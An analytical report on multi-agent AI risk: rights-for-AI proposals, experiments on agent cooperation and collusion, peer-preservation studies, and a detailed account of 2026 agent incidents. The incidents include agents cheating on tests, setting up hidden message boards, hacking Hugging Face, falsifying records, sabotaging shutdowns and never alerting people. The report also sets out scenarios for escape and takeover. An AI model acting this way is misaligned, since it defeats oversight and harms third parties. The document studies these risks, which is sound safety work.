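Trade can continue even if agents are better than people at everything. Salib and Goldstein imagine a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would need an hour and charge $300. The lawyer should still hire the accountant, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings. Similarly, an agent might pay people to look after its servers to free its scarce computer chips for more valuable work.

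Whether trade would restrain the agents depends on what they are short of. People can live without advanced chips, so agents that were short of chips would have a reason to hire people. But people and computers both need energy. If energy were scarce, each person the agents kept alive would use some of it, and Salib and Goldstein agree that the agents would then do better to seize the supply. They also agree that trade would not restrain agents that could defeat humanity with almost no losses. Their proposal is for agents that have some chance of winning a war but a lot to lose.

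Rights could also help such agents become more powerful. An agent could save its earnings, buy computers and influence, and attack once it no longer needed people. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. For example, agents would have to disclose how they used their computing power and could not improve their own abilities without human oversight. Penalties would have to reflect how far a breach moved the agent towards uncontrollable power, because the breach itself might do no immediate harm.

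#### Many owners, or one

The joining rule gives the proposal some extra support. An agent that owns nothing and expects deletion has little to lose from a failed revolt. If savings and contracts raised *c* from 1 to 16 while *b* stayed at 4, the agent's threshold for joining would rise from 20% to 80%. The agent would also have a reason to report other agents' plots, because a war could ruin its business. On this reasoning, property would make a population of different agents much harder to unite against people.

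Copies could undo that advantage. Salib and Goldstein's model treats all AI systems as one player, which they suggest may be accurate if the first very capable system exists as millions of copies with identical goals that can coordinate. They oppose giving agents a right to copy themselves, partly because an agent that could easily coordinate with its copies might no longer have enough reason to keep the peace. Separate bank accounts would do little to divide copies that all wanted the same thing, because they could treat the accounts as one fund and no copy would gain by informing on the rest.

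## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Whether copies would treat their separate interests as one is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to test it by putting groups of agents into small artificial worlds. There they can watch agents try to share information, limit their own gains for a common benefit, and act together without an enforceable agreement. A coalition would have to do all three to take over, although none of these experiments simulates a takeover itself.

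*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures in groups of AI agents into three types, based on the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to work together. In conflict, their goals partly differ and they miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none. This includes overfishing as well as war. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete. Miscoordination and conflict can cause accidents, but they also make it harder for agents to form a coalition. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents become more capable, while conflict and collusion could get worse.

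"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" lists seven risk factors, of which four matter especially in large populations. Network effects let a small fault in one agent spread to many. Selection pressures lead people to copy successful agents, along with whatever traits helped them succeed. Destabilising dynamics are feedback loops between agents that keep adapting to one another, as trading programs did in the American stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Emergent agency means a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has. The other three are private information, the difficulty of making believable promises, and weak security.

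### Agents that fail to help one another

Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of an old model, GPT-3.5, on different driving customs. One learned to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. Although both copies were competent drivers and had the same goal, together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

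In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether AI agents cooperate when cooperation is about as easy as it can be. Ten agents running on the same model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each needed four pieces of information, mostly held by other agents. A directory showed who held what. Agents lost nothing by asking for or sending information, and the sender kept a copy. Yadav and colleagues told every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue. A simple program that always asks, sends and submits completed 204 tasks. Agents using OpenAI's o3 completed 34, or 17% as many as the program, while agents using the weaker o3-mini completed 50% as many. Across eight models, general ability did not predict how well a group did.

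To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. The table gives each model's score as a share of the simple program's.

| Model | Agents do everything | Requests are automatic | Replies are automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

The two OpenAI models did nearly perfectly when help arrived automatically, so they understood the task. They did badly when they only had to answer requests, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that they were withholding information. Some of the agents' private notes support this by giving explicit reasons for not sharing. But o3-mini answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game and did much worse once the system sent every possible request, so the number of requests may partly explain its poor performance.

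Agents that won't share information with their own copies, even when they lose nothing by sharing it, are bad at conspiring. But these failures were easy to correct. A small bonus for sharing got the models that had withheld information to cooperate, and a few lines of explicit instructions roughly doubled the output of models that had struggled with the task itself.

Agent teams also fail in more mundane ways. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) examined more than 1,600 records of agent teams at work and sorted the failures into 14 types, including unclear roles, ignored messages and finished work that no agent had checked.

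In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a more realistic setting. They gave six agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, their own email accounts, storage and a shared chat service, and had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to break them. One agent refused to reveal a social security number contained in an email, but then forwarded the whole email with the number in it. Another mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two. When a researcher told two agents to keep answering each other, they did so for at least nine days, during which they designed a protocol for coordinating agents.

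That last case was less alarming than it sounds, because a person started the loop and the agents used only about 60,000 tokens in nine days, roughly the length of a short novel. Shapira and colleagues were surprised by how rarely their agents acted unprompted. Even an agent told to work autonomously usually asked its owner for directions, though faulty scheduling software may have been partly responsible. The agents also resisted some attacks, including a request to help forge emails. The study had no control group and deliberately looked for failures, so it can't show how often they happen.

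### Agents that use up what they share

The best-known test of conflict between language-model agents is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues built in 2024. Each run has five agents using the same model (*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, 2025). Every month they decide how much to take from a shared resource, such as the fish in a lake, and what they leave grows back. The best of 15 models kept the resource going in only 54% of runs. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most groups failed because the agents could not work out the long-term effects of their choices. If so, more capable models should keep the resource going more often.

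Some newer models still fail to preserve a shared resource when supplies are short. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3 that drew electricity from a shared, self-refilling reserve. Each agent's goal was to keep its own supply going. It could cut its use or store energy, but it could not talk to the others or see what they took. All three models preserved the reserve when it could refill fast enough to meet demand. When demand was 20% higher than the reserve could sustain, the reserve fell below the level at which it refilled fastest within five to seven rounds, and the agents later ran short.

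The ten firms that dropped their checks were each doing the best they could given what the others did, but these agents were not. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even selfish users would have preserved the reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before. The agents behaved as if they valued the future much less than that, and harmed themselves. This looks more like a mistake that better planning could fix than a situation that harms even agents that plan well.

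Communication and laws help to a limited extent. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents that shared a fishing lake write laws as short computer programs, test them and vote on them. Rehm ran 40 games in each condition, using eight models. When fish were plentiful, laws raised the share of games in which nobody starved from 52.5% to 75%, though after correction for multiple tests, the increase could be due to chance. When the lake could feed only four of the five agents, the share rose from zero to 2.5%.

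In those games with too little food, the group needed to lose a member or find food elsewhere. Agents often proposed expelling someone, but across all the games they passed only 1.6% of the proposals whose preview named the member to be expelled. Rehm then had agents vote on different versions of one expulsion law. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named the member, and 55% when the expulsion would happen only in some future crisis. Adding one sentence to the prompt could raise agents' support for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. When the group started with savings, it mostly shared them, and 10 of 40 games ended with all five members still in the group.

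The agents' reluctance to expel a named colleague is a fragile restraint. Agents that would reject a harmful plan with visible victims might approve one whose victims appear later, and whoever writes the prompt strongly influences the vote.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of getting selfish agents to cooperate. One of its games has the same structure as Salib and Goldstein's table of payoffs, with defecting (refusing to cooperate) in place of attacking. Six recent models all defected when they played such games once. They cooperated far more when they could sign contracts that paid one player for helping another, or hand their decision to a neutral mediator. Playing repeatedly helped much less if partners kept changing.

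These results are encouraging for Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let agents make contracts, because the models understood what contracts were for. The game enforced every contract, though, and a real court might not be able to. Agents could also use contracts with one another to hold a coalition together.

### Collusion without an agreement

Collusion is easiest to study in markets, where researchers can calculate what competitive prices would be. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that most experiments put near-identical agents in very simple markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) examines what happens when the agents differ.

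Four agents each ran a firm for 200 periods. They were told to maximise long-run profit and could not communicate. Each unit cost 1 to make. Each firm would earn 0.08 per period if all charged the competitive price of 1.33, and 0.20 if all charged 2.05, the price a monopolist would choose. A firm that cut its price to 1.50 while the rest stayed at 2.05 would earn 0.34 and leave the others with 0.08 each, so every firm had a strong incentive to undercut the others. Lee used the cheapest current models from four companies and ran each of 11 combinations 20 times.

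When all four firms used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit available from acting as a monopoly. Gemini firms captured 72% and DeepSeek firms 24%. GPT firms captured none, but only because their prices drifted so high that they lost customers. Mixing models made no significant difference on average, although markets with one firm of each kind were less collusive than the average single-model market. Which models were present mattered more. Including Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, made markets more collusive, while including Claude, which lowered its prices when its rivals did, made them less so. Markets with two or more GPT firms never settled.

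Variety alone is therefore weak protection. A mixed population may settle on whatever its most influential members prefer, or fail to settle because some members are erratic. However, keeping prices high is very different from plotting against people. The agents were pursuing the goal Lee had given them, at the expense of imaginary customers. They had no secret to keep and risked at most a month of poor results.

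The way owners set up agents also affects how they price. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could keep prices high when they saw every past price and chose a new one each period. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits, and revised their pricing every 25 periods, moved towards competitive prices when they played each other. Penalties may work better than requests, as Lee describes an earlier experiment in which outside enforcement reduced collusion between agents but telling them not to collude did not.

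Real markets provide some evidence, though from simpler pricing software. German petrol stations began using such software widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues report that profit margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations, and Lee adds that this happened only after both had adopted it.

### Do models protect one another?

Agents could form a coalition more easily if they were already inclined to protect each other. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave models routine jobs that would lead to another model's shutdown. In one, an agent had to grade a second agent's work, and an honest grade would have been low enough to get the second agent shut down. In another, it had to clear files from a server that held the other model. All eight models they tested sometimes misbehaved to protect the other model, for example by inflating grades, changing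 shutdown settings or copying the model elsewhere. They did so most often for models that had been cooperative in the past, at rates of up to 99%.

Dawn Song, who led research on AI models protecting their peers, says in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompts never mentioned doing so. The same article describes Google DeepMind research that traced earlier findings of self-preservation largely to prompts stressing how important the model's goal was. That criticism seems to apply less to Song's research.

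*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication on the forum LessWrong, confirmed the pattern in five models, although the rate for one differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also replaced the second agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, agents protected the human about as much as the AI. This is evidence against the idea that models are especially loyal to other AIs. They may instead have learned from human writing to be lenient with colleagues.

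For an owner who uses agents to check other agents, the cause hardly matters. If the only witnesses to a plot are agents that are lenient toward the plotters, the chance that one of them reports it may be lower than developers hope. It is more reassuring that some Claude models openly refused to carry out the shutdown, because people can see a refusal and respond to it, unlike a false grade.

### How alike are different models?

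The last section's calculations depended heavily on whether agents fail independently. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from other research, and because any surprising event makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction.

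A formula shows what such a correlation means. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors correlate at *r*, their average is as good as the average of this many independent forecasters:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

At a correlation of *r* = 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and a million would be equivalent to only 1.3. Three people with *r* = 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1 independent people, and a million to 5. Drexler's plan to have AI systems check one another's answers would therefore gain little from adding more models this correlated.

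*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Errors correlated at 0.83 between models, or about 0.65 with methods that give less weight to extreme cases. When a single model answered the same question repeatedly, its errors were unrelated once its average error on that question was subtracted. In this test, copies of a model varied independently around a shared mistake, so averaging answers from more copies would remove the random variation but leave the mistake.

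The evidence is less clear on whether buying models from different companies helps avoid shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models. The study of small models, however, found no clear difference within families. If greater accuracy does make models' errors more similar, a population of agents will become more uniform as its models improve.

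But models that make the same factual mistakes can still differ greatly in how they treat others. In Lee's markets, some models earned close to monopoly profits and others never settled. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude agents cooperated 80% to 90% of the time over many generations, while Gemini agents often fell below 60%. So far, the population looks more like a single agent when it judges facts than when it decides whom to help. The most important choice here is whether to join other agents against people. Nobody has measured how alike models are in that choice, and it may arise too rarely to measure in a small experiment.

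### From ten agents to a million

These groups had between two and ten agents, far fewer than the populations that worry people. Larger studies tend to follow one simple process. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation of up to a million agents in which a single malicious image spread harmful instructions from agent to agent. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the population. If the number of affected agents doubled each round, for example, 20 rounds would reach a million. In a test of their own, they had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles. At first the model could answer about 96% of factual questions from the articles, but by the eighth rewrite this had fallen below 60%.

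Both results came from weak models with no defences, and an owner who watched the traffic might stop an infection early. But they show why a test of ten agents could miss a problem that appears only after a long chain of contacts.

Short games can also miss slow changes. Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection by letting the more successful models make up more of the population. Cooperation increased when contracts or other supports were available, but without them selection would favour defection in the same games. A company that keeps whichever agents earn the most could therefore make its agents more or less cooperative, depending on the rules it sets.

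The stakes were also artificial, because no agent in these games could lose anything outside them. Some agents may have known that they were being tested. The LessWrong replication found that smaller Qwen models protected their peers more than larger ones did, and suggests that the smaller models may be worse at recognising a test. If so, the larger models' better behaviour might not last outside the laboratory. The games could also overstate the risk. Most of the models in Tewolde and colleagues' games justified their moves at least partly by self-interest and game theory. A model that recognises a famous puzzle may give the textbook answer but act differently when it is handling someone's real money.

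## The agent incidents of 2026 and how specialists read them

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked a real company, Hugging Face. The fullest public account of how the agents behaved is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

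### What the agents were trying to do

On 8 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that involve hacking into practice programs. Each agent had to get into its program through a specific weakness and bring back a hidden code as proof. Perhaps 30% to 40% of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed that they shared a system for downloading software, where they could leave notes for others. One left a note asking for help. Within three hours 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages, and by the end of 13 July the total had passed 70,000 messages and files.

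The agents soon worked out the hidden codes without solving the exercises, and could have passed by handing them in. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had got the codes. Hundreds of them then spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI had not set up. Over about two days they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. About 7% of the agents whose records the investigators studied also falsified small parts of those records.

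About 20% of the agents active on the message board were taking part in the attack until one agent showed that it could work. As the attack gathered pace, more than 90% of the 533 active agents joined. One would expect such a sudden jump if each agent joined only when success looked likely enough. Most also had their own reasons for joining. Among 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour, 97 mentioned wanting to know more about the scorer, 21 mentioned helping the others, and 25 said another agent had assigned them the work.

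About 95% of the agents involved ran on a single unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so their hundreds of decisions were not independent. Agents sometimes had the same idea separately. For example, two agents invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, and the second apparently had no information about the first. The 90% figure is therefore better evidence of how one model behaves in one situation than of how AI agents behave in general. It also covers only agents that had found the board, and most of the tens of thousands in the tests never used the board.

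### How they worked together

One agent did much of the organising. The agent that had started the board was working on the same exercise with a much smaller computing budget, so it sent this agent a bundle of notes and let it take over. The new organiser handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that one agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with far more time.

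The agents also developed rules. An agent could claim ownership of a job, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case a shared file disappeared and its owner stopped answering. Another agent had a backup but hesitated because only the owner was supposed to replace the file. It looked at what the group had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when the countdown ended without a veto. The owner later returned and thanked it. Other agents followed the rules in name only. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead.

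Some experiments could crash the agent that ran them and ruin its chance of passing. Agents still volunteered for these, and other agents recruited volunteers, usually from those with little computing budget left. One volunteer tried to put off its experiment by two hours. Another agent told it that it had nothing left to lose and that the result would save hundreds, and the volunteer seems to have gone ahead.

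Olson's theory would predict a good deal of free-riding in a group this size, yet Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of it. These agents behaved very differently from the laboratory agents that withheld information from their own copies. One reason may be that many volunteers had little to lose by helping, because they thought they had already spoiled their own chances. An agent that still expected to pass was more careful. It proposed one kind of risky experiment and prepared to run it, then removed it minutes before handing in its work because the experiment might have ruined the agent's own result. But at least one agent volunteered while it still had a very large budget left, after others had urged it to sacrifice itself.

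The agents also got in one another's way. One asked others to hold off on changing shared work, found it overwritten anyway, and suspected that whoever did it was reckless or malicious. Several set off false alarms and apologised. Others confidently predicted when their systems would next restart, and were wrong. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages with cryptographic keys, but at least one agent trusted a signature without checking it. A group of 1,200 human strangers would probably have been no better organised after four days.

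### Why nobody told a person

Many agents wrote in their working notes that the attack went beyond their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another carried on but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to some data, another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. But these concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One noted that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

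Wijk and colleagues searched the records of about 1,300 agents and found between three and six that considered alerting a person. No agent did, although if each had independently had even a 1% chance of reporting, there would have been about a dozen reports. Some thought reporting was not their job. Others thought there was no one to tell because no user was present, and did not look for another way to report. A few raised their concerns with the other attackers on the message board.

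The agents' failure to report trouble suggests indifference more than an agreement to hide it. They often tried to get around automated security checks, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to hide from people. The 1,200 agents had no obvious way to report trouble, and together they provided no more protection than a single agent that kept quiet. Giving them one might have helped, though nobody has tested that on these agents.

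### Could people stop them?

OpenAI had already tried to fix the problem once. Earlier agents had used a similar message board in June, and on 4 July their heavy traffic caused an outage. OpenAI paused some tests, replaced the shared system and wiped the messages. Within about a day of testing restarting on 7 July, new agents had set up another board, so wiping the messages had not removed the tendency to look for other agents.

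Ending the agents' runs worked better. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents ended the runs, but they do not know what. The attack faded, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. One of those agents guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

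OpenAI therefore failed to foresee what its agents would do, keep them on task, or correct them at the first attempt, but the agents still depended on computers that people could turn off. The agents had no warning of the stop on 12 July, so it does not show whether they would have resisted. OpenAI has said that agents continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July.

### How far to trust the account

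The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and many of the records were millions of words long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read and classify them, although some of the attackers ran on the same model. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Counts such as the 97 out of 100 are therefore approximate, and the agents may have been less coordinated than the anecdotes suggest.

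Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and OpenAI could remove confidential information. They also say they knew a report like theirs might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their choices, but they stand by their conclusions.

The agreed scope did not cover whether the agents would have done something much more harmful in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour. Both questions matter a great deal for existential risk. An OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some of the cooperation may have been a learned habit that carried over to situations where nobody wanted it.

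In an incident at the UK AI Security Institute the same month, an agent misbehaved without a group to encourage it. During a test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and turned off safeguards against hacking. Its October 2026 analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, says that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often if told that its target was a real and unrelated person, though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

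An agent can therefore do something it describes as wrong without peer pressure. The message board mattered in the OpenAI case because it let one agent's discovery reach hundreds of others within hours.

### Halfway to takeover?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave a more alarming reading in her own name. She wrote that, compared with the cheating on tests known about six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She meant that the agents had moved a long way in their numbers, cooperation, ambition and willingness to deceive, not that a takeover was more than 50% likely.

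Cotra also expects that the most advanced agents will be able to keep a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027. She has not predicted a takeover by then. In her scenario, the hidden group would recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. It would gain influence as the company handed more of its work to AI. By the time it controlled the company, governments and armies might depend on the same models.

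Some of what happened in July supports her. The agents passed on notes and jobs, which kept projects going after individual runs had ended. Of the 100 agents that joined the attack around its busiest hour, 66 mentioned a broader interest in getting hold of shared computers or login details. Instrumental convergence predicts this, since such things are useful for almost any goal.

All the agents on the board had exercises to pass, which gave them a common interest for a few days. A group that spent months taking over a company would need a lasting goal that passing an exercise could not satisfy. Cotra replies that the agents made little effort to hide from people and could easily have made more, so a later group might give less warning. This is a good reason not to count on another warning, but it concerns what agents could do if they had a lasting goal, and the July records do not show that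 these agents had one.

### The internet in six to twelve months

The most widely reported forecast came from Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and more if AI becomes more powerful without better safeguards.

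Amodei wrote this in September 2026, so his period runs from March to September 2027. He forecasts what agents could do by then if developers have not fixed the misalignment. He is concerned because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, which speeds up progress, and because less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that some experts find such a takeover far-fetched because the internet is so divided. Agents would have to get into many separate systems with different software and owners. But the article also describes a faulty software update in 2024 that grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world because so many organisations relied on one supplier. An attacker might therefore be able to cause enormous harm without taking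 over the whole internet.

Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from new technology. In the same article, he describes how agents might escape their developer's control by renting or hijacking computers elsewhere and moving themselves there, where the developer could not switch them off. The July agents did use some outside computers, but there is no sign that they moved themselves there, and they stopped when their runs at OpenAI ended. In Aguirre's scenario, agents would have to make that move and then find enough money or stolen computing to keep running.

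Amodei also has a commercial interest in the subject. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that a commercial race makes harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should regulate itself. Amodei's commercial interest does not make his forecast wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence from people who do not run AI companies. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed laws that would place independent evaluators inside companies and limit how fast AI can improve itself. He also wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small.

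### Bad training and poor security

Other specialists see a more ordinary failure. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told ABC News that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do. He said their training had rewarded them for communicating, and that no security engineer would have approved such a lax test environment. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the attack an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue.

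Experimental evidence supports the importance of security. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a study of 1,800 agent runs that varied the pressure to reach a goal, the strength of the rules and the opportunity to break them. Agents caused effects outside their permitted limits only when the rules were weak and they had an opportunity to break them. Restoring the rules eliminated these effects.

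Better isolation would probably have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but poor security does not explain why more than 90% of the agents on the board chose to attack. Misra's point about training does explain it, but is not very reassuring. If OpenAI's training produced agents that would help strangers attack another company, and OpenAI did not know this until they had done it, OpenAI did not understand what it had trained. This is the kind of mistake that worries people who fear misaligned agents.

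The two explanations are also complementary, because an attack needs both willing agents and a security flaw they can exploit. Security is easier to improve when one company owns all the agents and can change the whole system in a day. When agents have millions of owners, someone will always have left a system insecure. Good security at the largest companies would still help a great deal, since they run the most capable models, but the agents' dispositions matter more when owners are numerous and careless.

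### What larger groups of experts have concluded

The broadest expert judgements mostly come from before the July attack. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025, showing them one another's answers after each round. They estimated that 18 of 24 kinds of risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if current practice continued. For misaligned AI, the estimate was about 17%, falling to 9% with practical, affordable safeguards.

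Risks from interactions among many agents were one of the 24 kinds of risk the experts assessed. With safeguards, the experts gave every kind at least a 5% chance of catastrophe and only five kinds a chance above 10%. Multi-agent risks were not among those five, so the experts put their chance between 5% and 10%.

These estimates include events far short of human extinction, because the study counted anything that caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. Hurricane Katrina would qualify by its cost alone, and so would Amodei's botnet. Forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths, still about a tenth of humanity, produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, according to the study. The different thresholds probably explain most of the gap. Part of it may also come from who answered, since specialists in a danger tend to rate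 it higher than good general forecasters do.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026, judged that AI systems were not yet capable of causing a loss of control with no clear way back, but were improving in relevant areas, such as working on their own for longer. Its experts disagreed widely about how likely such an outcome is. The report says an active loss of control requires three things, and the July attack bears on each of them. The agents had access to real systems. They had some tendency to undermine oversight, although they directed it mostly at an automated scorer. They did not come near the capability to prevent people from regaining control.

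The newest of these assessments appeared in October 2026, but it covers only systems released up to mid-2025. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate. It rated the overall case "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. Most of the studies suggested danger, but they used artificial situations, and none gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in the real world.

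The review found some evidence for deception and for cheating on tests. Its two studies on replication disagreed. The evidence leaned against models having situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, partly because researchers could not separate real self-knowledge from memorised facts.

The July attack fills part of the gap that the review identified, because the agents cheated and attacked on real systems and nobody had built them to demonstrate bad behaviour. But it does not strengthen the case that agents have a strong drive for self-preservation, since some volunteered for experiments likely to end their own runs. The most surprising thing about the attack was that the agents cooperated, but none of the review's eight properties concerns cooperation. A list of dangerous traits in single systems could miss a group whose members look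 fairly harmless individually.

### What would make an incident existential

*The Loss of Control Playbook* compares incidents by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The Hugging Face attack scores low on severity. Amodei says nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The attack was somewhat more persistent than OpenAI expected, because a new board replaced the old one, but people contained it within days. A botnet that did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage would be far more severe and much harder to remove. It would still not be existential if people could rebuild their networks, even at great cost.

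Carlsmith likewise treats a trillion dollars of damage and permanent disempowerment as separate steps in his argument. The amount of damage an incident does is also a poor guide to how much it reveals about existential risk. The faulty update of 2024 did far more damage than the July attack, but it involved no agents that might try again. Although the July attack did little damage, it showed that hundreds of agents would help one another do something they recognised as wrong.

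The *Playbook* suggests paying attention to how much AI systems could do if something went wrong. It describes a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger entirely. Companies and governments move towards this state whenever they let agents run important systems without a way to take over from them, even if the agents have behaved perfectly so far.

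Ending the runs and cancelling some login details was enough in July, but it would not be enough against agents that paid for their own computers in a dozen countries, or that ran hospitals and power grids nobody could operate without them.
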